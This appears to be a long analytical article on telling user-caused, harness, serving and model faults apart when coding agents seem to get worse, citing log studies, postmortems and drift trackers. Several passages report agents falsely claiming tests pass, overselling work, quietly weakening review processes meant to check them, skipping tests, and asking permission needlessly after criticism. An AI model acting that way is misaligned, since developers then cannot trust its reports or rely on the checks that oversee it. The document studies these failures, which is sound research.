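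Eliav tested models with between 10 and 160 rules for a single answer, such as words to include or a number of paragraphs. By 80 rules, none of the five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, followed them all in any answer. The models may still have followed most of the rules, since a model that followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time would follow all of them in only 1.7% of answers.

Adding rules can also make a model worse at following each one. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews many experiments on this effect. In one, the best of 20 models included only 68% of the required words when given a list of 500. In another, which tested style and format instructions over 50 turns, compliance fell from the first turn to the last by more than 11% with one instruction and by more than 38% with several. Power users typically have long sessions and long rule files, so their agents may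 break each rule more often, as well as break more rules per session.

The choice of checker can matter as much as the number of rules. Kutomanov cites a test with ten instructions in which 21.3% of answers followed them all when checked by a program, but 65.7% did when judged by a model. A developer who uses a model to find broken rules in old logs may therefore miss many violations.

Real rule files for coding agents seem to have less effect on whether the work succeeds. Gloaguen (2026) found in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* that agents generally followed the instructions in these files, but that the files didn't generally raise success rates and added more than 20% to the cost. Khatri (2026) compared 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* and found no measurable effect on correctness, though the experiment could rule out only effects larger than 10 to 15 points.

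The layout of the file may not matter much either. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports that nobody had validated common advice, such as keeping the file under about 300 lines, by varying one feature at a time. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions and found no detectable effect of a file's structure on compliance. But the file's content can matter a lot. In another experiment the second paper covers, one added sentence raised the share of choices in which agents went with the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. Someone looking for the cause of a strange habit should therefore read what is in the rule file before considering its length.

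### Telling the four situations apart

Each explanation predicts a different result when someone reruns the task with one change or applies the same definition of failure to other sessions.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it | Who else should see it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user caused the behaviour | Replay the task with neutral wording or without the user's memory | The failure becomes much rarer | People with similar habits or settings |
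| The user's tasks exposed a weakness | Run the task with another person's messages and set-up | The failure remains about as common | People with similar tasks |
| Many rules gave more chances to break one | Count failures per applicable rule, then replay without the rules | The rate per rule is ordinary, and the agent acts the same way without the rules | Most users, though few would call it a failure |
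| The user noticed more | Have someone label this user's sessions and other people's without knowing whose they are | The rates are similar | Most users, usually without knowing |

When the developer removes the rules, they still have to score the new runs against the removed rules. Otherwise violations disappear from the count because the rules no longer exist. If an agent writes long commit messages equally often with and without a rule against them, the rule only caused the behaviour to be counted. If the messages get shorter when the developer removes 150 unrelated rules, the number of rules was part of the cause of the long messages.

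Greenblatt's hard tasks, careful checking and hook may all have contributed to what he reported, so testing one explanation doesn't rule out the others.

What the user notices is the hardest influence to test, because the log doesn't record the user's attention. Other people's sessions are an imperfect comparison, even if someone labels them the same way, because they involve different tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that "expert nitpickers" were the most common type of user in SWE-chat, so careful correction isn't unusual, at least among developers who share their logs.

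### An angry correction

In another invented session, the agent fixes the leap-day bug correctly. The next morning, the website still rejects 29 February because the server is running the previous day's build. The developer types, "You broke this AGAIN. Stop guessing." The agent apologises, undoes the correct fix and writes a different one. From then on, it asks for permission before every edit.

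By the evening the developer has logged five new failures. The agent undid a correct fix, kept asking for permission, wrote a commit message in the wrong format, overlooked a second date parser and skipped the slow tests. The developer concludes that the model has got worse.

An experiment in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) suggests where the first failure came from. In each of 365 tasks, an agent started with or produced correct work, then received a message, file or other input that falsely attributed a later problem to that work. The project contained evidence supporting the work, but the agent couldn't access the facts that would have settled the question. The researchers ran 14 recent models in Claude Code and counted how often the models damaged the correct work.

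| Model | Runs with damage to correct work |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 60.1% |

Some agents did this even after finding the evidence that supported their work. The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, where an agent can often check. In the leap-day case, the agent might have been able to find out which build the server was running. Mao and colleagues also didn't test true accusations, so the results don't show whether the models that resisted false blame would have resisted justified criticism too.

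The developer's message combined anger with a false accusation. To separate their effects, the developer could restore the code to its state just before the message and try four versions of the message, 20 times each. Suppose the agent undoes the fix 9 times after the original message, 8 times after a calm version of the same accusation, once after an angry message that doesn't blame the fix, and never after a neutral report, "The website still rejects 29 February." The accusation would then be the cause, and politeness alone wouldn't have helped.

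The same replays can show whether the agent still asks for permission after a neutral message. If it doesn't, the developer probably caused those requests too. If it does, the cause may be something earlier in the conversation, which the replay would still contain. A fresh session with only the code and a summary of the task would help test this.

The other three failures may have nothing to do with the morning's message. The agent might get the format of commit messages wrong one time in a hundred, and the developer has enough formatting rules that something goes wrong most days. Another developer's agent, given the same project and a polite request, might also overlook the second parser. The older logs might show that the agent had been skipping the slow tests for weeks.

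The developer found out about the slow tests because they had started checking. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) tracked users' messages after they first challenged an agent's report. Excluding the challenges themselves, 30.7% of these messages expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 17.9% in a comparison sample. Some of these users reran builds or tested the result themselves, which turns up more problems. But the agents in these sessions may also have continued to make more mistakes, so the figures don't show how much of the dissatisfaction came from closer attention.

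The developer's mood can also affect later messages. In an experiment in *How Human is AI?* (2026), people who blamed ChatGPT for poor work then wrote more hostile emails to a human subordinate than people who praised it. They might also have been harsher with ChatGPT if they had gone back to it.

After such a day, a developer might add "You keep breaking the date parser" to CLAUDE.md, which would repeat the false accusation in every future session. When Mao and colleagues put the accusation in the project's files, agents accepted it and damaged the work in 39.7% of runs.

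### Whether this excuses the model

Many people object to studying how users shape a model's behaviour because it seems to blame the user. They argue that users get angry, forget requirements and write indirectly, and that a product for the public should cope. Chen and colleagues start from the same principle, arguing that an assistant shouldn't do less work because of how someone phrases a request. Their experiment included synthetic versions of four varieties of English, and the Indian English version cut GPT-5.6 Terra's success by 14.7 points on one set of tasks. This doesn't mean that Indian users should change their English. The researchers also deliberately exaggerated the dialect features, so the loss in real use is probably smaller.

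The experiments mostly support this objection, showing that a failure induced by the user can still be a fault in the model. In Mao and colleagues' tests, the same accusations led GPT-5.6 Sol to damage correct work almost four times as often as Claude Sonnet 5, so how an agent responds to false blame depends heavily on the model. Developers can also reduce some of these weaknesses through training. *Found in Conversation* (2026) raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on instructions given in pieces from 44.7% to 71.7%. Shim and colleagues raised a small model's average success rate from 78.8% to 86.9% by training it on conversations with difficult users.

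Knowing what triggered a failure helps people choose the right remedy. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, long-winded requests lowered accuracy by 26 points when the assistant searched emails by matching keywords, but by only 3 points with a better search method, so most of the loss could be avoided without improving the model. For false accusations, Mao and colleagues tested a written rule that an agent must have new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. Across two models and four harnesses, the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 13.2%. Users can add such a rule themselves, whether the fault lies with them or with the model.

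The trigger also determines how often other people should expect the failure. If it happens only after a false accusation:

failure rate = share of sessions with a false accusation × failure rate after one

Suppose an agent undoes correct work after 40% of false accusations. A developer who makes a false accusation in one of every five sessions will see this failure in 8% of sessions. Users who make one in every hundred sessions will see it in 0.4%. The developer's report would be accurate and the weakness real, but anyone who took 8% as the rate for other users would overestimate it by a factor of 20.

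## Telling a model fault from a product fault

A failure the user didn't cause could still have several causes. Suppose an agent forgets in the afternoon what the developer told it in the morning. The developer sees the same thing on screen whether the cause is the model, the product, or chance variation between runs.

| Cause | How it could make an agent seem forgetful | Evidence that would point to it |
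| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | This version of the model makes poor use of early messages | The problem starts with a new model version and appears in every harness and on every cloud platform |
| Serving system | Some servers return worse output than others | It comes and goes with no change on the user's side, or the same model on another platform doesn't have it |
| Harness | Compaction loses the instruction or, as in April 2026, a bug discards the model's earlier reasoning | It starts with a new client version and disappears when the user sends the same text straight to the API |
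| Default setting | A lower effort level makes the model reason less about what came before | It disappears when the user sets the old value explicitly |
| Chance | The model happened to produce a poor reply | Repeated runs fail no more often than they used to |

In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied in a comment, which Willison (2024) reproduced, that the model is a static file and that every server loads the same copy and runs the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote. This is a good argument that the weights hadn't changed, but it applies to the serving system only if the servers are identical, which they were not sixteen months later.

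### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and offers it through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in this system that made Claude's replies worse in August and early September 2025.

| Bug | Models and dates | Effect |
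| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; first fix on 4 September | Ordinary requests went to servers set up for a context window of a million tokens |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | Very unlikely tokens got high probabilities, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies and syntax errors into code |
| Lost tokens | Haiku 3.5, 25 August–4 September; probably some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | The software that picks the next token sometimes overlooked the most probable one |

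The third bug dates back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. The cause seemed to be rounding. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some of the calculations to 32 bits, and the two versions could rank different tokens first. In late August 2025, Anthropic fixed the rounding and removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a second fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together).

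Anthropic reports the share of requests affected only for the routing bug. From 5 August, the bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers sent many more of them to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. It never exceeded 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. A user who ran the same tasks on two platforms could therefore have found that the weights weren't the problem.

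*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) states that the bugs went undetected for weeks despite affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. That is accurate but easy to misread, because the share was closer to 0.8% for the first 24 of the 30 days before the fix.

### How one user can get most of the bad replies

The routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up requests were likely to go there too.

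Suppose 16% of requests are going to the wrong servers and each developer sends 50 requests in one session. If the router picked a server for every request, developers would get 8 bad replies on average, and only about one in 6,000 would get none. If it picked once per session, 16% of developers would get 50 bad replies and 84% would get none. The overall share of bad replies is the same in both cases, but in the second, one developer's 50 bad replies count as a single observation because they all result from one routing choice.

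If a fault affects only some servers, two colleagues with the same model, client and settings could disagree about whether Claude was broken, and both would be describing their sessions accurately. They couldn't find the reason in their logs, because a session log doesn't normally record which server answered. Anthropic received contradictory reports like this.

About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. That is fewer than we would expect if each request were routed independently. With 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests misrouted, anyone who sent 44 of them would have had a 30% chance of at least one error, and a coding agent can send that many while handling two or three prompts. Sticky routing would explain the gap, although some users presumably used other models or made only a few requests.

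Anthropic mentions stickiness only for follow-ups, which suggests that it applied to a conversation rather than permanently to a user. If so, each new session had its own chance of hitting the bug. If that chance was 16%, someone who ran eight sessions had a 75% chance of at least one bad session but almost no chance of all eight being bad. A power user was therefore more likely than others to encounter the bug, but one who found every session bad for a month was probably seeing another problem as well.

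### Why the evaluations missed it

During most of August, the routing bug was too rare for an ordinary benchmark to detect. If 0.8% of tasks went to a wrong server, the score would have dropped by less than one point even if all of them had failed. Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a corrupted token breaks a line of code, an agent can run the code, see the error and fix it, and the benchmark records a pass.

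Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, to catch errors like the routing bug. A test that goes straight to a healthy server can't detect a fault in the router.

The lost-token bug was hard to reproduce, even for engineers looking for it, because it depended on which operations ran before and after and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so a user couldn't tell the bug from bad luck. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

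Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the investigation too, since they limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback. Pressing the feedback button gave engineers a transcript to examine, which complaints on social media usually didn't include. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change.

The company's public notices lagged behind as well. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's log of the incident, listed two resolved bugs on 9 September and credited detailed user reports with helping to isolate them. It named Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 as affected, and reported that Anthropic was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. It did not add until 12 September that one of the bugs had also affected Opus 3. An Opus 3 user who checked on the 10th would have found no mention of that model. The lack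 of a reported fault on a status page is therefore weak evidence that the servers are working properly.

Routing errors are much easier to find when requests fail outright. OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025) describes a bad routing rule that sent requests to the wrong service in June. Most requests to one part of the API failed, and OpenAI removed the rule within 13 minutes. At Anthropic, the misrouted requests still received fluent replies, so there were no failures to count.

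Anthropic denied that it was deliberately cutting quality, as it would again in 2026. In the denial, which Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, the company said it never lowers quality because of high demand, the time of day or server load. Server load does affect what a model writes, but the reason is unrelated to saving money.

### The same request, a different answer

A language model gives every possible next token a score, z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

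P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

The model then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. A higher temperature, T, makes the draw more even, and as T approaches zero the model picks the top-scoring token every time. In theory, the same prompt at temperature zero should therefore always produce the same text.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues, Thinking Machines, September 2025) reports a test in which a large open-weight Qwen model was sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

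The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When a model generates text, as He and colleagues show, the calculations give identical results if the server processes exactly the same set of requests. This rules out the explanation many engineers assumed, that the order varies because a chip's parallel cores finish at unpredictable times.

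But servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch keeps changing. It is larger when the server is busy, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which shifts the scores very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the shift can reverse them, and the rest of the reply may differ. When Thinking Machines made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this raised the time from 26 seconds to 42, even after some optimisation.

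So a model may well answer differently at 5 p.m. than at 5 a.m., but this mechanism doesn't make the busy-hour answers worse on average. A bug that depends on batch size, such as Anthropic's lost-token bug, could make them worse. A user would need many runs of the same task at both hours to tell the two apart.

When two possible next tokens are nearly tied, a small difference can lead a coding agent to open a different file. It may then find a different explanation for the bug and edit different code. A single replay is therefore unreliable even at temperature zero.

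### Testing which model an API serves

People outside a company can test whether an API is serving the model it names. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison of two samples. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and calculates how alike the replies are:

distance = average similarity within sample A + average similarity within sample B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

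Two replies count as similar if they have the same tokens in the same positions. If both samples come from the same model, replies from different samples are about as alike as replies from the same sample, so the distance between the samples is close to zero. Simulation shows how large a distance chance alone would produce.

With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as a hidden watermark or quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a company offers a particular model) for Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, some by more than a different model would have.

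Outsiders have no trusted copy of Claude or GPT to compare with. They can compare an API's output with its earlier output, which reveals a change but doesn't show that the original was genuine. They can also compare a reseller's output with the official API's, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did for three resellers. One reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" both gave replies statistically different from OpenAI's on two benchmarks. A reseller that passes may still be dishonest, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

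Sending hundreds of prompts every hour gets expensive, so later methods look for signals in a single token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send just the letter "x" and record the log probabilities the API reports for the first token of its reply. These wobble from request to request, so the test compares averages:

S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

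Checking log probabilities hourly would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. Monitoring 189 endpoints for more than four months revealed 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of four providers asked about some of the earlier cases, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. The log probability checks can't distinguish a new model from new server software, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities.

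*Token-Efficient Change Detection* gets round the second limitation by looking for prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other, and a tiny change in the model can make it return the same one every time. Over 23 days, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes in 8 of 53 endpoints. One provider's changelog confirmed a case in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had started going to a 14-billion-parameter one.

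These tests would not help much with most complaints in this field. The 2026 study monitored endpoints that cost an average of $1.20 per million output tokens, far less than the models power users tend to choose for difficult work. The tests also work best when every request goes to the same altered model, but Anthropic's error initially misrouted only 0.8% of requests. Log-probability tracking compares windows of 24 hourly samples, so at that rate five out of six windows would have contained no misrouted request. All of these methods query the API, which Anthropic said was unaffected in April 2026, so they would have missed the three changes to Claude Code.

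### What a daily tracker can detect

A tracker that runs the whole product can detect faults in the harness as well as in the model. MarginLab built its tracker in response to Anthropic's 2025 postmortem. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, it runs 50 programming tasks a day from the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark through the ordinary Claude Code client, and reports a drop when the pass rate falls by more than chance would explain.

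If the agent normally passes a share p of n independent tasks, 95% of results should fall within this distance of p:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 56% and n = 50, the margin is 13.8 points, which matches the threshold MarginLab gives for a single day. The tracker would miss a drop of that size half the time, because random variation would make the measured drop smaller than the threshold as often as larger. For the tracker to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop, the drop must be about 2.8 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root in the formula. If the earlier pass rate is also an estimate from the same number of tasks, the drop must be larger by a factor of √2.

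| Tasks | Drop needed for an alarm | Drop detected 80% of the time, known baseline | Same, with a baseline of equal size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 (one day) | 13.8 points | 19.7 points | 27.8 points |
| 350 (one week) | 5.2 points | 7.4 points | 10.5 points |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | 2.6 points | 3.7 points | 5.3 points |

(MarginLab's own weekly and monthly thresholds are slightly lower, at 4.8 and 2.3 points.)

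By this calculation, the tracker would probably have missed the bug that prompted it. If misrouting had stayed at its worst-hour level of 16% for a whole day, and every misrouted task had failed, the expected pass rate would have fallen by 9 points, from 56% to 47%. An alarm requires a drop of 13.8 points. The limits on message length that Anthropic imposed in April 2026 lowered performance on one of its evaluations by about 3%. Detecting a 3-point drop 80% of the time takes about 2,150 tasks, or 43 days at 50 a day, but those limits lasted four days.

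The formula overstates the margin of error if the 50 tasks are the same every day. Suppose the agent always passes 22 of them, always fails 16 and has an even chance on the other 12. Its average is still 56%, but only the results on those 12 vary, so the margin shrinks to about 7 points. However, the tracker then measures little outside those 12 tasks. It can also miss faults that its tasks don't trigger, like the idle-session bug in 2026.

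Large, lasting changes are much easier to see. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown found that the pass rate rose about 11 points, from 54% to 65%, between one model version and another. With several weeks of data on each side, a change that large is unlikely to be chance.

Even a clear drop in Claude Code's score doesn't show which part of the system caused it. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that the same GPT models scored higher in OpenAI's Codex client than in a bare harness with only a command line. The gain ranged from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5, so the harness can matter as much as a new model version. A tracker could help locate the fault by running the same tasks each day in both Claude Code and a bare harness. A drop in Claude Code alone would point to its harness or settings, while a drop in both would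 point to the servers or the weights.

### The 2023 disputes about GPT-4

A fixed test can measure a real change and still give the wrong impression of it. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, then noticed that every number in the test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, they found that the March version labelled almost every number prime and the June version labelled almost every number composite. The model's usual answer had changed, but both versions were bad at the task.

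The comparison also couldn't show whether a model could deteriorate under an unchanged name because, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, it compared openly different versions.

In December 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, and OpenAI replied that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November. One developer, Rob Lynch, reported that GPT-4 Turbo wrote shorter answers when told it was December than when told it was May, as if it had learned that people slow down before the holidays. Ian Arawjo, a researcher, repeated the test and found no significant difference. The complaint had more support than the seasonal theory, since OpenAI released a new version in January that it said was meant to reduce laziness.

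### What a log needs for attribution

Some failures have no identifiable cause even in a complete log. To find the cause of the others, a user needs to keep at least the following.

- The exact model identifier for every request. "Opus" isn't enough, because the name covers several versions. The identifier shows which model the user asked for, though it can't prove which one answered.
- The client version. Anthropic had fixed all three of the April 2026 problems by version 2.1.116, so the version number shows whether a session could have had them.
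- The settings in force, including the ones the user never touched. If the log records only what the user changed, a new default for the effort level leaves no trace.
- The system prompt, with the project's instruction files and the tool definitions. If the client hides part of it, the version number is the next best thing.
- The time of each request, with its time zone, and the platform that handled it. Strange characters from Opus 4.1 on 27 August 2025 fit Anthropic's corruption bug, but the same characters on 30 August don't. Request identifiers are worth keeping too, for the kind of lookup that Cherny did on JamesSwift's sessions.
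- The results of a fixed task, run before and after the suspected change.

The fixed task should use a frozen copy of the code and an automatic check. The agent should sometimes fail it, so that results can improve or worsen. The task also needs to be run repeatedly. If the agent passes 18 of 20 runs in an ordinary week and 10 of 20 in a bad one, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time, but a fall from 18 to 16 could easily be luck.

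If results on the fixed task get worse, the user can repeat it with the old client version, then with the old settings, and then on another platform. If results don't get worse, the problem may come from the user's recent work or from a fault that the task doesn't trigger. The user has to do the first set of runs before anything goes wrong, because reinstalling an old client doesn't restore the servers it used to run against.

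## What large log studies add and what they miss

A developer whose agent fails in 7% of sessions can't tell from their own logs whether that rate is typical. Sessions from hundreds of other developers can show whether it is, at least among people like those developers. Those sessions also include failures too rare for most individual developers to encounter. But researchers can't read 20,000 transcripts themselves, so they use a language model for most of the reading. They are also limited to sessions that someone was willing and able to share.

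### Whose sessions they are

SWE-chat draws on sessions from developers who installed Entire, a tool that saves each agent session alongside the code it produced, and pushed the results to public GitHub repositories. By September 2026, Baumann and colleagues had almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users, an average of about 30 each. If every user contributed equally and the correlation between sessions from the same user (r) were 0.1, the design effect would make these worth about 4,500 independent sessions, compared with at most 10 from a single user.

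The first release, in April, had almost 6,000 sessions. Several findings changed as the collection tripled.

| Measure | First release | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code turns where the user interrupted or pushed back | 44% | About 50% |
| Recent sessions where the agent wrote over 99% of the committed code | Over 40% | Over 50% |
| Length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds | More than 100 minutes | 55 minutes, over the whole period |
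| Most common type of security flaw | Unsafe file paths in JavaScript, the majority | Changeable version tags in GitHub's automation, 33% |

An apparent trend in turn length can disappear with more data. In April, the longest turns seemed to be getting steadily longer over three months of data, but over eight months their length only fluctuated. The first release had about 63,000 prompts, so the longest 0.1% could have included only about 63 turns, and a few people running big jobs could have produced the rise.

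The April figures may still be correct for the sessions they covered. The users, the models and the mix of projects all changed as more people adopted the tool. But the figures described early adopters of Entire, including the company's own developers, rather than coding agents in general.

The developers' decision to share isn't the only filter, since SWE-chat also lacks the sessions whose output they threw away. A model rated the recorded sessions for success on a scale from 0 to 100, and the mean was 73.2. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 30% of all sessions were abandoned and unrecorded, the true mean would be 51.2. That figure is what you get by scoring every abandoned session as zero:

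0.7 × 73.2 + 0.3 × 0 = 51.2

If the correct average for abandoned sessions were 30 instead, the mean would be 60.2. SWE-chat can't show how many sessions developers abandon, however large it grows.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) captures some of what SWE-chat misses, because it covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people who didn't have to publish their logs. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those by apparent novices ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. These figures make an abandonment rate of 30% across all sessions look pessimistic. However, if an agent writes 500 lines and the developer deletes them all, Anthropic doesn't count the session as abandoned, and SWE-chat never receives it.

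### Counting the user's objections

The 50% figure for pushback and interruptions includes cases where the agent did nothing wrong, so it isn't a failure rate. The labelling model's instructions count a change of requirements halfway through a task as a correction, and give "on second thought, skip the tests" as an example.

The labels are also fairly rough. To save money, Baumann and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which matched human labels on whether a prompt was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases, compared with 83 for GPT-5.4. Two human annotators agreed with each other 94% of the time, so people don't find the question very hard. If all of the small model's mistakes went in the same direction, the true share of pushback prompts could be about 20 points above or below the measured one. The researchers advise against taking the labels at face value.

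How often users push back also depends on the kind of work. In the first release, the rate for front-end coding was 75%, perhaps because people often need to see a page before they know what they want. A front-end developer who objects to three in four replies may therefore be using an agent that performs no worse than usual.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat with 14,789 that developers had published using another logging tool, SpecStory. GPT-5.4 read each of the 20,574 sessions as a whole and listed episodes of "misalignment", which the paper defines as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back. The model had to quote evidence for each episode and, in a second pass, check whether that evidence supported the claim, so an objection alone was not enough.

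The second pass rejected 46% of the 29,896 episodes, leaving 16,118. In about two-fifths of the rejected cases, the main problem was that GPT-5.4 had flagged something the developer hadn't complained about. Most of the rest depended on things the log didn't show. For example, GPT-5.4 had often marked an agent as skipping work that it might have done outside the recorded chat. A power user who asks a model to find failures in their own logs, and doesn't check the answers, should expect both kinds of mistake.

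When Tang and colleagues tried a shorter version of the check, without the list of common errors, it kept 74% of episodes instead of 56%, which would have raised the count by about a third. They read 30 of the extra episodes and judged 27 to be false. Experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 episodes kept by the full version to be genuine.

The most common problem was that the agent broke an explicit constraint, which happened in 38% of the 16,118 episodes. It misread what the developer wanted in 27%, misreported its own work in 23% and wrote faulty code in 18%. An episode could count under more than one problem.

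In 26.85% of episodes, GPT-5.4 couldn't determine the cause from the log. For false reports such as "All tests pass", the figure was 48%. Even the episodes that did get a cause often lack the explanation a developer needs. The largest category, at 36%, is "instruction-following failure", which means the agent didn't follow a clear instruction. That doesn't show whether the weights, the harness or a setting was responsible. Two human experts agreed on the cause only 65% of the time, so a better labelling model might not help much.

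The study also can't show how often agents catch their own mistakes, because an episode enters the dataset only if the developer objects. Only 9% of episodes had a visible resolution. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself. The 3% excludes errors that an agent noticed and fixed before anyone complained.

The overall rate of misalignment per user turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but false reports made up a growing share of the remaining problems. That share can grow without false reports becoming more frequent. Suppose agents cause 100 problems per 1,000 turns, including 15 false reports, and a year later cause 60, still including 15 false reports. The share has risen from 15% to 25%, although developers encounter false reports just as often. When Tang and colleagues analysed code editors and command-line tools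 separately, the rise in the share of false reports wasn't statistically significant in either.

### Why bad sessions follow each other

Large studies can measure how much people and projects differ. Tang and colleagues compared consecutive sessions in the same repository. The probability of misalignment in a session was 0.519 if the previous session had misalignment and 0.336 if it had none.

A bad session may cause the next one, for example by leaving broken code behind. But the same numbers could arise if no session had any effect on another. Suppose agents have problems in 62% of sessions in half of all repositories, and in 20% of sessions in the other half. A bad session is then more likely to come from the first half, and so is the session that follows it:

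P(bad after bad) = (0.62² + 0.20²) / (0.62 + 0.20) ≈ 0.52

P(bad after good) = (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.38 + 0.80) ≈ 0.34

Comparing sessions that are further apart could distinguish between these explanations. The correlation between neighbouring sessions is about 0.18 (0.519 minus 0.336). If repositories simply differ, it should still be about 0.18 for sessions ten apart. If each session affects only the next, it should fall to about 0.03 for sessions two apart and soon approach zero. The researchers have released data on every session, so anyone could check this without rereading transcripts.

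Some of the problems clearly come from the set-up. In one case, an agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's version of PowerShell didn't accept, and it will probably do this again unless somebody tells it which shell it is using. Malformed commands like this were about four times as likely as usual to appear in a session if the previous bad session also had them. For faulty code, the likelihood rose by only about 60%.

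If differences between repositories explain the whole correlation, even an unlimited number of sessions from one repository would provide only as much information as about five or six independent ones. This clustering is stronger than the r of 0.1 used in the earlier examples, though neighbouring sessions may be more alike than distant ones.

Success rates also vary with how well users understand the task. Anthropic had a model rate each user's understanding, then counted the sessions that succeeded and had hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or a commit. Novices met this standard in 15% of sessions, and users at intermediate level or above in 28–33%. The comparison adjusted for the type of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user worked in software.

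This could mean experts get better results from the same agent. But the model rated expertise and success from the same transcript, and one of its clues to expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so someone whose session goes badly for other reasons may be rated as less expert. The evidence of success has a similar problem, since it can include the user's own confirmation. Managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software engineers, and Anthropic suggests managers may just be more likely to tell the agent when it has done what they asked.

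### Severe cases and Greenblatt's experience

Greenblatt's essay about agents overselling their work led a team at Transluce to check how often this happened to other people. In August 2026, they published an analysis of 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from their own use of coding agents. Claude Opus 5 applied a detailed rubric to each transcript. For every case marked severe, GPT-5.6 Sol argued as strongly as it could that the behaviour was absent, then decided whether to overturn the verdict.

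Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions, and in 1.9% the agent severely weakened a process meant to check its work, such as a review, without the user's permission.

One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened review. If this user contributed only a small share of the sessions, severe cases occurred in about 1% of everyone else's sessions. The Transluce team suggest that the user's sessions may have contained unusually explicit review rules, which gave agents more chances to break one. Many other sessions had no review process to weaken. If only a quarter of sessions had one, severe cases would have occurred in 7.6% of those sessions.

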